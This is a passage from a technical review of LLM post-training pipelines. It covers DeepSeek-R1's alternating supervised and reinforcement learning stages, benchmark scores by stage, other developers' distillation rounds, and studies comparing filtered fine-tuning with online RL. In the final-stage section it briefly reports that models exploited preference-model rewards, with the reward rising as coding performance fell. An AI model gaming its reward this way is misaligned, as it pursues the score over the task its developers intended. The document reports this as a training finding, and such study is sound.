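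DeepSeek trained on this data for two to three epochs (complete passes) in batches of 128, or roughly 12,600 to 18,900 updates. The learning rate began about 17 times higher than the one used in RL. A cold-start set of 5,000 examples would give only about 40 updates per epoch. The second round was large enough for the base model to learn much more than a format.

DeepSeek started this round from the base model, although *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the round as further training of Dev2. The base model therefore had to learn Dev2's skill from the examples. If training had continued from Dev2, a high score afterwards would show only that SFT had done little damage.

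DeepSeek's general case for alternating the two methods is that RL can discover ways of reasoning that people would not have written down as examples, while SFT can handle tasks such as creative writing, where no reliable reward exists and a model trained by RL alone may learn to exploit a flawed one. Readability has little part in this argument. On this account, the second SFT round mainly broadens what the model can do, and the readability filter is an extra precaution.

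### The final reinforcement learning stage

In the last stage, DeepSeek trained Dev3 with RL for 1,700 steps. It still rewarded reasoning problems by checking the answers and still applied the language consistency reward. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text. Only the last 400 steps included general prompts, scored by models trained to predict human preferences. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training on such scores taught the model to exploit them. In one test run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

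The helpfulness preference model scored only the summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness preference model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. Some of what a reader finds acceptable in R1's traces may therefore come from this last stage rather than from either supervised round.

DeepSeek reports that traces often mixed languages during RL, especially when the prompts were in several languages. Guo and colleagues mention this in their account of the final stage, but the first preprint makes the same remark about the earlier stage, so it may be a general observation. If it applies to the final stage, then a supervised round whose reasoning data contained no mixed-language traces did not stop the mixing. The released model still mixes languages to some extent. R1 may reason and answer in English when a question is in neither English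 nor Chinese.

### Scores by stage

Guo and colleagues tested all five models on 21 measures. The table below gives their results and the supplement's breakdown of programming problems by difficulty. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
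| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium problems | 58.78 | 73.31 | 81.76 | 81.42 | 83.45 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 17.09 | 23.21 | 30.36 | 33.16 | 34.44 |
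| Codeforces (percentile among people) | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
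| Arena-Hard (open-ended answers) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 85.6 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| FRAMES (questions on long documents) | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
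| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| CLUEWSC (Chinese pronoun resolution) | 93.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese general knowledge) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (obscure facts in Chinese) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 best shows what the second supervised round did. Dev3 was trained from the base model, yet it reasons about as well as Dev2, the RL checkpoint whose traces it was trained on. It scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2 on AIME, 2.8 higher on hard programming problems and 0.5 higher on GPQA Diamond, but 0.3 lower on medium programming problems and 0.5 lower on MATH-500. The general data is probably not the source of this skill, because DeepSeek-V3 shares the base model and much of that data but scores only 39.2 on AIME and 36.2 on LiveCodeBench. The distillation reading predicts this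 result, and the R1 pipeline is good evidence for it.

It is harder to tell whether Dev3 surpassed Dev2 at reasoning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so Dev3's 4.1-point lead is a little over one extra problem. A real gain could come from filtering for correct answers, which trains the base model on Dev2's successes but not its failures, or from the wider range of problems.

The clearest gains at this step were outside pure reasoning. Aider-Polyglot rose by 19 points, and AlpacaEval and IF-Eval each rose by about six. Guo and colleagues attribute the Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval gains to the added software engineering and general data. This is plausible because those examples resemble the tasks that improved, but RL had also raised Aider-Polyglot by 19 points in the previous stage, without any such addition to the supervised data.

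Some scores fell after each supervised round and recovered in the RL stage that followed. C-Eval fell from 92.8 to 85.7 after the first supervised round, rose to 91.9 with RL, fell to 86.4 after the second supervised round, and rose to 91.8 with the final RL stage. SimpleQA and MATH-500 followed the same pattern, though MATH-500 moved within a much narrower range. Each supervised round started again from the base model, so imperfect copying of the earlier model's behavior would cause such dips.

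On factual questions, the supervised round may have trained Dev3 to copy DeepSeek-V3, much as it did with Dev2 on mathematics. The factual examples came from V3's training data, and Dev3's scores on C-Eval (86.4) and SimpleQA (24.9) nearly match V3's (86.5 and 24.9). The match could be a coincidence, as the two models differ by three points on DROP.

RL accounts for most of the measured progress in reasoning after the cold start. The first RL stage added 15 points on AIME, 16 on the Chinese olympiad and seven on hard programming problems. The final stage added less on most of these benchmarks. However, it raised the Codeforces rating by 283 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the stage's coding gains as marginal.

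The final stage also brought the largest gains on open-ended answers, 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain needs some caution because DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that V3 made using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward and the benchmark were based on similar standards.

### R1-Zero compared with R1

R1-Zero still beats the finished R1 on some hard reasoning tests, scoring 75.8 against 71.5 on GPQA Diamond and 88.1 against 78.8 on the Chinese olympiad. One explanation is that making the reasoning readable reduced the model's ability somewhat, which would fit DeepSeek's hypothesis that human patterns limit exploration.

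Any such loss appears to have occurred at the cold start, when the olympiad score fell by 30 points and the GPQA Diamond score by almost ten. Every later stage, including the second supervised round, regained a little on both tests, so the readability filter in that round does not appear to have lowered these scores. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. Rewriting the cold-start traces could also have damaged the reasoning, for example if translation removed something useful, but DeepSeek did not train a model on the unedited traces to test this.

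R1-Zero also had much more RL. Its training took 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1, not counting the hours spent creating the supervised data. Late in its run, R1-Zero could write responses of up to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first RL stage, and DeepSeek reports that its performance jumped when the limit rose. A longer run at the higher limit might have let R1 match R1-Zero.

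The size of R1-Zero's lead over R1 on GPQA Diamond is also uncertain. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports R1-Zero scores of 73.3 on GPQA Diamond and 71.0 on AIME. The revised version raises these to 75.8 and 77.9 but leaves R1's scores unchanged, so the lead on GPQA Diamond grows from 1.8 points to 4.3.

R1 scores far higher than R1-Zero on most tests that involve following instructions or presenting an answer, with 83.3 against 46.6 on IF-Eval and 87.6 against 24.7 on AlpacaEval. It is also clearly better at programming, scoring 65.9 against 50.0 on LiveCodeBench.

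IF-Eval scores offer some support for the idea that supervised rounds restore abilities that RL weakens. R1-Zero scored below the base model's 58.6, so it had become worse at following format instructions during RL. The cold start raised the score to 71.7, the largest gain of any stage. DeepSeek credits R1's strength on this test to instruction-following data in the later stages, but most of the improvement over R1-Zero came before those stages. The rewritten responses in the cold-start data, with their orderly layout and full summaries, are a likelier cause.

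None of these benchmarks measures how readable the traces are. IF-Eval tests whether a response has the required format. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, DeepSeek showed the judging model only the summary, to keep long traces from influencing its judgment. R1-Zero's summaries contained little more than a final result, so they would score low even if its traces were clear. A model with unreadable traces could still do very well on both benchmarks if its summaries were well written.

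### Confounds and missing measurements

Between Dev2 and Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base weights, widened the set of problems, introduced V3 as a judge, applied the readability filter and mixed in general data. Any of these changes could affect both the scores and the style of the traces. The V3 traces, for instance, introduced a prescribed style. Even if R1's traces are much easier to read than Dev2's, the published results are not enough to attribute the difference to the filter.

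The effect of the cold start is also hard to isolate. R1-Zero and Dev1 differ in training method, amount of training and the rewriting of the traces. After the cold start, R1 went through two RL stages with a language reward, so its readability could come from at least four sources: the rewriting, that reward, the filter and the general traces written by V3.

An ablation, which repeats a training run with one component removed, could separate these effects. DeepSeek published an ablation only for the language consistency reward. It did not report results for R1 without the second supervised round, or with that round but without the readability filter. R1-Zero is the closest to a pipeline without supervised rounds, but it also lacks the language reward, the general data and the preference training.

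DeepSeek reported no readability score for any of the five models. It counted reflective words during R1-Zero's training but did not repeat the count for the later checkpoints, and it gave no figures for its remark that R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero. The only evidence on readability for the second round is therefore a comment that Dev2's output was sometimes chaotic, a description of the filter and a few sample traces.

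DeepSeek could easily have measured at least one part of readability by applying the formula for its language consistency reward to the model's outputs on a fixed set of problems at every stage. It could have tested the filter's immediate effect with one more fine-tuning run that included the rejected traces.

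## What other developers report about their supervised rounds

DeepSeek used R1's second supervised round to widen the model's abilities, and also filtered the data for readability. Developers who published related pipelines later in 2025 and in 2026 mostly run such a round to save RL time or to combine several specialised models into one, and seldom mention readability as a reason. Some recent pipelines also use on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model scores each token. This method doesn't produce a set of accepted traces that could be filtered.

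### GLM-4.5's agent training

Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-4.5, trained three specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then combined them. It used the repeated loop to train the agent specialist, which searches the web and works on software.

In the RL stage after the cold start, the reward depends on the accuracy of the final answer for web search tasks and mainly on tests for coding tasks. If the model writes a malformed tool call, the run stops and scores zero. The reward does not take into account how the reasoning is written.

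Zhipu then fine-tunes on the RL model's responses instead of the cold-start examples and resumes RL on harder tasks. *GLM-4.5* does not specify which weights Zhipu fine-tunes, but Zhipu probably repeats the cold start from the same base model, since the new responses replace the cold-start data.

Zhipu's main reason for its supervised rounds is efficiency. RL needs new attempts throughout training, and the model has to run searches or tests in each one, whereas fine-tuning can reuse the same saved responses several times. Starting RL from a stronger model also makes harder tasks usable, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per task, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success, compared with 81% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

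In reasoning experiments on a smaller model, Zhipu tested whether harder problems help. Partway through RL, it switched to problems with no success in eight attempts but at least one in 512. AIME scores kept rising, while the scores of a model kept on moderately difficult problems levelled off. This supports raising the difficulty, but the experiment did not involve self-distillation.

Zhipu does not show that the distillation step is needed. The RL model already succeeds more often than the cold-start model did, so Zhipu could have moved it straight to the harder tasks. Copying its responses into another model does not by itself raise the success rate. The step might help because filtering removes failures, or because a restart brings back some of the variety that RL had removed, as *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* argues for its own restart. Zhipu does not compare the loop with continued RL, and it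 reports neither the number of rounds nor the scores before and after a round. Its claim that the loop improves performance further is therefore plausible but unproven.

The stated purpose is consistent with the distillation interpretation, but it doesn't show what happens to the style of the traces, and Zhipu did not measure that either.

### Combining specialists through filtered text

Zhipu also used a supervised round to combine its three specialists. It fine-tuned the base model on millions of samples from them, so the specialists contributed only text, as Dev2 did in the R1 pipeline. Some samples contain full reasoning and others only an answer, so the combined model can respond either way.

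The filter removed responses that were repetitive, very short, cut off or in an invalid reasoning format. It checked correctness where a question had an objective answer and used reward models for subjective questions. For tool use, it checked that calls followed the protocol and that the run reached the expected end state. Repetition and format affect readability, but Zhipu lists no test for mixed languages or for the soundness of the reasoning steps.

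Zhipu found that dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest responses from this data improved results in mathematics and science by 2–4%. Generating four responses for each remaining prompt added another 1–2%. Long responses tend to come from hard problems, so these gains fit the idea that the round works by transferring difficult reasoning. The selection also favours long traces, which are not generally easier to read.

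### Where the training examples come from

Upstage, a Korean company, built Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model for Korean and English. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a "feedback loop" in which Upstage added successful trajectories from preliminary RL runs to the supervised data. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including any tool calls and their results.

Upstage expects SFT to teach complete lines of reasoning and RL to recombine their steps, sometimes in ways absent from the training data. If that is right, the loop turns RL's new combinations into examples for a model to imitate. Its purpose is distillation, but Upstage does not report the number of loops or a comparison of training with and without the RL trajectories. It reports 60 points on Tau²-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service, before any dedicated RL. That score came from training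 on simulated agent data alone, so it is not evidence for the loop.

Some of Upstage's filtering could test for endorsed reasoning. The company trained a classifier to estimate problem difficulty, based on how much five model configurations disagreed about each problem. For the hardest problems, people inspected the reasoning and the response before Upstage accepted an example. Upstage does not say what the inspectors looked for, how many traces they rejected or whether the RL trajectories went through the same check.

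Zhipu's later model GLM-5 also has a supervised stage built partly from RL output. For coding and agent tasks, *GLM-5* (2026) describes improving the examples with RL-trained specialists and rejection sampling. Zhipu also filtered within trajectories. When an attempt contains an error, the faulty segment stays in the text, but its tokens do not count in the loss:

$$-\sum_t m_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

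Here m is 0 for tokens in a faulty segment and 1 for all others. The model learns to correct a mistake without learning to make it. A filter that accepts or rejects whole responses can't do this, because it keeps or discards the mistake and the correction together. The same method could in principle exclude an unreadable passage or an unsound step while keeping the rest of a useful trace. Zhipu describes the method only for errors in coding and agent work, and doesn't explain how it finds the errors or how much masking them helps.

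MiniMax built the supervised data for its M2 models by large-scale rejection sampling, scoring the samples with checks specific to each kind of task and then cleaning the accepted ones. However, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a single supervised stage followed by several stages of RL, without alternating back to SFT on the RL model's responses.

Much of the M2 data also came from outside the pipeline. For web research and office work, MiniMax collected trajectories from a rotating set of unnamed "strong teacher models". For application development, it appears to have sampled from its own models, but with detailed instructions from human experts that corrected known habits such as overusing gradient backgrounds. MiniMax then left part of these instructions out of the training examples so that the model would learn to follow them by default. Like DeepSeek's rewriting of its cold-start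 traces, this can introduce a style that the model rarely produces unprompted.

MiniMax examined the reasoning more closely than Zhipu did for GLM-4.5. It scored reasoning traces against a rubric before training on them, and for tasks without a mechanical check it compared candidates on both the trajectory and the finished product. It does not report the rubric's criteria or the effect of applying them. The M2 models improved a great deal between releases, gaining 33.8 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from M2 to M2.7. MiniMax links the largest gains to new kinds of training data, but it also developed its RL system over the same period, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

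### Leaving readability to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek removed mixed-language traces before its second supervised round. Zhipu, MiniMax and Upstage all describe correcting language problems after SFT.

In a part of GLM-4.5's last RL stage called "pathology RL", Zhipu penalized mixed languages, repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs. Even at 1%, a group of 16 responses has only a 15% chance of containing a faulty one, so the penalty would rarely apply. Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger the faults. If a prompt triggers one 30% of the time, almost every group of 16 will contain an example.

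The low rate also means that a supervised filter could have added little at that point, since removing one trace in a hundred barely changes the training data. Zhipu's figure is for a model that had already been through a filtered supervised round. That round may have helped keep the rate low, but Zhipu doesn't report the rate before it.

MiniMax penalises language mixing during RL and rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning, so RL itself pushes the model towards readable traces. Upstage leaves language errors, repetition and formatting to a final phase of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The readability of the finished models could therefore come from these later stages, although correcting a fault late does not prove that the supervised round failed to correct it.

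Zhipu explicitly tried to re-anchor GLM-5, but during the RL stage for general tasks rather than in a supervised round. It introduced responses written by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors" after observing that optimisation on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic writing. A filtered supervised round would have the same problem because it also relies on model-written text. Zhipu describes the anchors for responses and does not mention reasoning traces.

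### On-policy distillation

SFT on accepted traces uses fixed examples that another model wrote. If the student makes an early slip in its own attempt, it can reach a point unlike anything in those examples. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token along the way. With π for the student and π_T for the teacher, training lowers

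$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

SFT lowers the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the training examples instead of the student's own text. Developers can put the new objective into an existing RL system by scoring each token with

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

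Suppose the student writes a Chinese word, to which it assigned a probability of 5%, in an English trace. If the teacher assigns the word 1%, the score is −1.61 and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher assigns it 20%, the score is +1.39 and training makes it more likely. GRPO would give the word the same score as every other token in the response.

Zhipu uses this score in the last training stage of GLM-5 because, it says, training for one objective after another gradually erodes skills from earlier stages. The final checkpoints of those stages serve as teachers, and the prompts come from each teacher's own RL training set. Because the teacher provides the comparison, Zhipu needs only one response per prompt, instead of the 32 it uses in reasoning RL. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of teacher as "a memory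 of a previous training stage". Zhipu says the stage recovers lost skills quickly, but gives no before-and-after scores in its description.

DeepSeek used the method to merge specialist models into *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained each specialist in a different domain by fine-tuning and then GRPO, and distilled more than ten teachers into one student. The student learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the coding specialist. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position, because scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy estimates and often makes training unstable.

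The pipeline for V4 largely follows the one for DeepSeek-V3.2 but replaces its mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation. Each specialist still begins with SFT. DeepSeek claims that the new method avoids the loss of performance that often comes from mixed RL or from merging the specialists' weights directly, but it gives no figures for the comparison in its account of the method.

The third use is preparation for RL. Meta trained *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model small enough to run on a user's device, with its larger model Muse Spark as the teacher. Meta found that an intermediate stage of on-policy distillation consistently gave better results after RL than going directly from SFT to RL. Zhipu gave the same purpose for GLM-4.5's self-distillation, but Meta did compare pipelines with and without the extra stage. However, Meta gives no figures for this finding, and a larger teacher can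 contribute skills that the student never learned in its own RL. Alibaba's Qwen3 models also used on-policy distillation from larger models to smaller ones, according to the survey.

Developers have therefore mostly added on-policy distillation to the filtered supervised round rather than replacing that round with it. GLM-5, for example, was trained with both. When a developer relies on distillation to pass on reasoning, the pipeline no longer has the step where a readability filter would usually apply. The distillation objective is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its errors. In the earlier worked example, the RL checkpoint wrote readable traces 40% of the time and was right 72% of the time. A perfect student of that checkpoint would match both rates, while ideal SFT with filters for correctness and readability would raise both to 100% on the training problems.

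Filtering the student's attempts would not solve this. If the teacher writes more readably than the student, the teacher's low probabilities on an unreadable attempt help correct the student, so discarding the attempt would also discard the correction.

The choice of teacher matters more. An earlier checkpoint with clearer traces could pull a student back toward its style, which would be re-anchoring without a filter. But GLM-5 pairs the prompts from reasoning RL with the checkpoint from that stage, so on those problems the student learns to write like that checkpoint, whether or not its traces are clear. A developer could add a readability reward to the token scores, or filter the examples the teacher learns from before its own RL stage. Filtering helps only if the teacher's traces stay readable through that stage.

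### The reported designs compared

The table includes R1's second round for reference. "Not given" means that the developer's description of the stage does not specify the item.

| Model and stage | Starting weights | Filter | Number of rounds | Stated purpose | Result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, second supervised round | Base model | Correct answers; no mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks | Two, counting the cold start | Readable reasoning and wider abilities | AIME 2024: 74.0 to 78.1 |
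| *GLM-4.5*, agent loop | Not given, probably the base model | Not given for this step | Repeated, number not given | Save RL time and raise performance | Not given |
| *GLM-4.5*, combining specialists | Base model | Format, repetition, correctness, reward models, tool use | One | Merge three specialists | Not given |
| *Solar Open Technical Report*, SFT | Model after pretraining and mid-training | Success; human checks on hard problems | Loop, number not given | Refine reasoning | Not given |
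| *GLM-5*, SFT | Base model | Rejection sampling; faulty segments masked | One | Better coding and agent examples | Not given |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, SFT | Base model | Task-specific checks; rubric for traces | One | Teach reasoning between actions; prepare for RL | Not given |
| *GLM-5*, on-policy distillation | Model from the preceding RL stages | None described | One | Recover skills from earlier stages | Not given |
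| *DeepSeek-V4*, on-policy distillation | Not given | None described | One | Merge more than ten teachers | Not given |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B*, on-policy distillation | Model after SFT | None described | Not given | Learn from a larger model; improve later RL | Gain reported without figures |

Only the DeepSeek-R1 paper reports scores for the models before and after the supervised round, and those scores measure accuracy rather than readability. Companies that keep their leading models closed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish too little about these stages to be included in the table.

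## Experiments comparing filtered fine-tuning alone with online reinforcement learning

A supervised round with a correctness filter might raise accuracy by itself, as well as copying what RL found. This effect is hard to isolate in a full pipeline because the round always follows an RL stage. Several research groups have therefore trained one model only by sampling, filtering and SFT, and another by online RL, which keeps drawing fresh attempts from the current model. Filtered fine-tuning ranged from 18 points better than online RL to more than 15 points worse. These results are mainly relevant to the distillation reading, since a round that improves accuracy by itself does more than copy. Nearly all of these studies measured accuracy rather than readability, so the effect on readability remains unclear.

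### Expert iteration and PPO on Llama 2

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) published an early comparison, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, before today's reasoning models existed. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on SVAMP, a similar set.

For expert iteration, the researchers sampled 96 solutions to each training question and removed wrong answers and duplicates. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the remaining solutions and those from earlier rounds, and repeated this until accuracy on held-out questions stopped rising. PPO ran for 4,000 updates, with four attempts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

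The table gives GSM8K scores for models first trained with supervision on the dataset's own solutions and for models that started from a prompt with two worked examples.

| Training | 7B, single answer | 13B, single answer | 7B, right at least once in 96 | 13B, right at least once in 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| SFT, then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
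| SFT, then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| Prompt only | 5% | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| Expert iteration without SFT | 31% | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| PPO without SFT | 32% | 41% | 50% | 83% |

Expert iteration outperformed online reinforcement learning after SFT, and the two methods performed about equally without it. But on SVAMP, where the team tested only models without SFT, expert iteration scored 14 points higher with the smaller model and 18 points higher with the larger one.

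After SFT, PPO reached its best accuracy in about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration needed roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling. When the team cut expert iteration from 96 samples per question to four, it needed about as many total samples as PPO on GSM8K, but its final accuracy fell by a few points. PPO was therefore probably slightly better on that dataset with the same number of samples.

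Havrilla and colleagues attribute the similar results to limited exploration. If neither method finds solutions very different from those the pretrained model already tends to write, PPO gains little from its more elaborate updates. As evidence, they report that a 7B model trained with two epochs of SFT instead of four solved only 36% of problems with a single answer, but solved 76% at least once in 96 attempts, almost as many as the PPO model. They add that PPO has a larger advantage in environments where the same action can have different results, which is not the case when writing out a solution.

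The exploration argument is less convincing for the models that skipped SFT. The 13B model initially solved only 27% of problems with 96 attempts at each, and either method raised this to 83%. As the argument predicts, this is no higher than SFT alone achieved, but the models reached it with almost no access to the dataset's written solutions. Much of the rise may come from learning to answer in the expected form.

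### A small model on which PPO won clearly

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found a large advantage for PPO over filtered fine-tuning. They pretrained their own models, most with 150 million parameters, so that they knew exactly what the training text contained. This text included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format: short Python functions in TinyGSM, code between special tags in OpenMathInstruct1, and prose in OpenMathInstruct2.

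The team then trained these models on GSM8K problems. For expert iteration, they sampled 64 attempts per problem, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them for two epochs. Each later round sampled from the newest model but restarted training from the pretrained one. On a 150M model whose pretraining text included eight copies of TinyGSM, PPO reached 60%, while expert iteration was still below 45% after three rounds.

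By the reported settings, expert iteration drew 192 attempts per problem over three rounds and PPO drew about 80 (eight in each of ten passes), so a shortage of samples does not explain the gap between them. The learning rate does not seem to explain it either, since most of the other rates the team tried gained only one or two points in the first round.

The study also tracked the format of the solutions. When the pretraining text contained all three formats, PPO moved the model almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Expert iteration also moved the model toward that format, but after three rounds the model still had only a slight preference for it. Two rounds on billion-parameter models gave similarly small changes in accuracy and format.

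Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute the slow shift to the restarts. This is plausible because a short round of fine-tuning leaves some of the pretrained model's mix of formats in place, and the next round starts from that same mix. But filtering would be slow even without restarts. If TinyGSM solutions were right twice as often as the others and those accuracies stayed fixed, each ideal round would double the odds of that format, an eightfold change after three rounds. PPO makes many smaller updates, each building on the last. Removing duplicates could slow the shift further if short programs repeat more often than prose does. The team did not test expert iteration that continued from the previous round's model, so the cause remains uncertain.

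PPO's faster shift was not always toward the more accurate format. When the pretraining text contained more OpenMathInstruct1, the model settled on that format under PPO even though its TinyGSM solutions were initially more accurate. Final accuracy was lower than in the run that settled on TinyGSM.

### Resampling throughout training

Expert iteration refreshes its data only a few times. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests filtered fine-tuning with data refreshed as often as in online RL. In each iteration of this method, called RAFT, the current model generates four responses to each of 1,024 mathematics problems and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones.

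The second version, RAFT++, uses two techniques from PPO. It weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and stops reinforcing a token once that ratio has risen too far. The comparison also includes Reinforce, a simple policy gradient method that here uses a reward of +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

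| Method | Trains on wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes, unless all four are wrong | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT achieves 88% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 84% on Llama, and RAFT++ achieves 99% and 95%. Frequent resampling probably helps because the first step of fine-tuning on a model's own correct responses is also a reinforcement learning step. RAFT takes only a few steps before it draws new data, so its later steps stay close to reinforcement learning steps.

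RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown followed a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A low-entropy model writes similar solutions each time, so the filter has fewer new ones to select. Loosening the limit on how much token probabilities could increase kept entropy higher on Llama and improved RAFT++ late in training.

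Xiong and colleagues then asked why GRPO beats Reinforce. When every response to a problem is wrong, Reinforce penalises all of them, whereas GRPO learns nothing from that problem, as *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) also points out. Llama was right 13% of the time on the test problems before training, and a model with that success rate fails all four attempts at more than half the problems (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57). Reinforce would therefore spend much of its early training lowering the probability of wrong responses on problems where it had no correct response to make more likely.

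Removing problems whose sampled answers were all wrong improved Reinforce more than any other single change. Removing problems whose answers were all correct and dividing rewards by their standard deviation each had little effect. The team concludes that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from implicitly filtering out the all-wrong problems.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because the test used only Llama and measured reward on the training problems. A variant of Reinforce that subtracts the average reward within each group also complicates the conclusion. Like GRPO, it gives all-wrong groups a score of zero, yet it did not improve on Reinforce. Discarding a problem may have different effects from giving it a score of zero, for instance on the effective batch size, but the study does not settle this.

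### What wrong answers contribute

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested positive and negative rewards separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each, using only the correct responses in one run and only the wrong ones in another.

| Training | MATH, single attempt | MATH, right at least once in 256 | AIME 2025, single attempt | AIME 2025, right at least once in 256 |
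|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training on correct responses alone comes within about two points of GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on MATH, but the model can no longer solve some problems it used to solve occasionally. Penalising wrong responses improves single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO does, without that loss. When the two were combined, with the reward for correct responses cut to a tenth, the model solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts.

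Raising the probability of right responses and lowering that of wrong ones are in principle the same update. The two probabilities sum to one, so lowering the total for wrong responses raises the total for right ones by the same amount. With unlimited samples, the gradients of the two objectives that Zhu and colleagues define would be identical. The difference must come from using a small sample and from practical details of the optimiser.

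Suppose a model can continue a solution with token A (probability 0.5), B (0.3) or C (0.2), and only B and C lead to correct answers. If the model samples B and training rewards it, B's raw score rises in proportion to 0.21, while A's falls by 0.15 and C's by 0.06, even though C is also correct. If the model samples A and training penalises it, A's score falls by 0.25, and the scores of both correct tokens rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, B's by 0.15 and C's by 0.10.

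*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses wrong answers within supervised learning. The old policy is a mixture of its correct and wrong responses, weighted by the pass rate, so the wrong responses carry information about the correct ones. Suppose a model passes 25% of the time and begins 40% of all attempts with a certain step. If half of its wrong attempts begin that way, only 10% of its correct attempts do ((0.40 − 0.75 × 0.50) / 0.25). NFT uses this relation to train one model on both correct and wrong responses.

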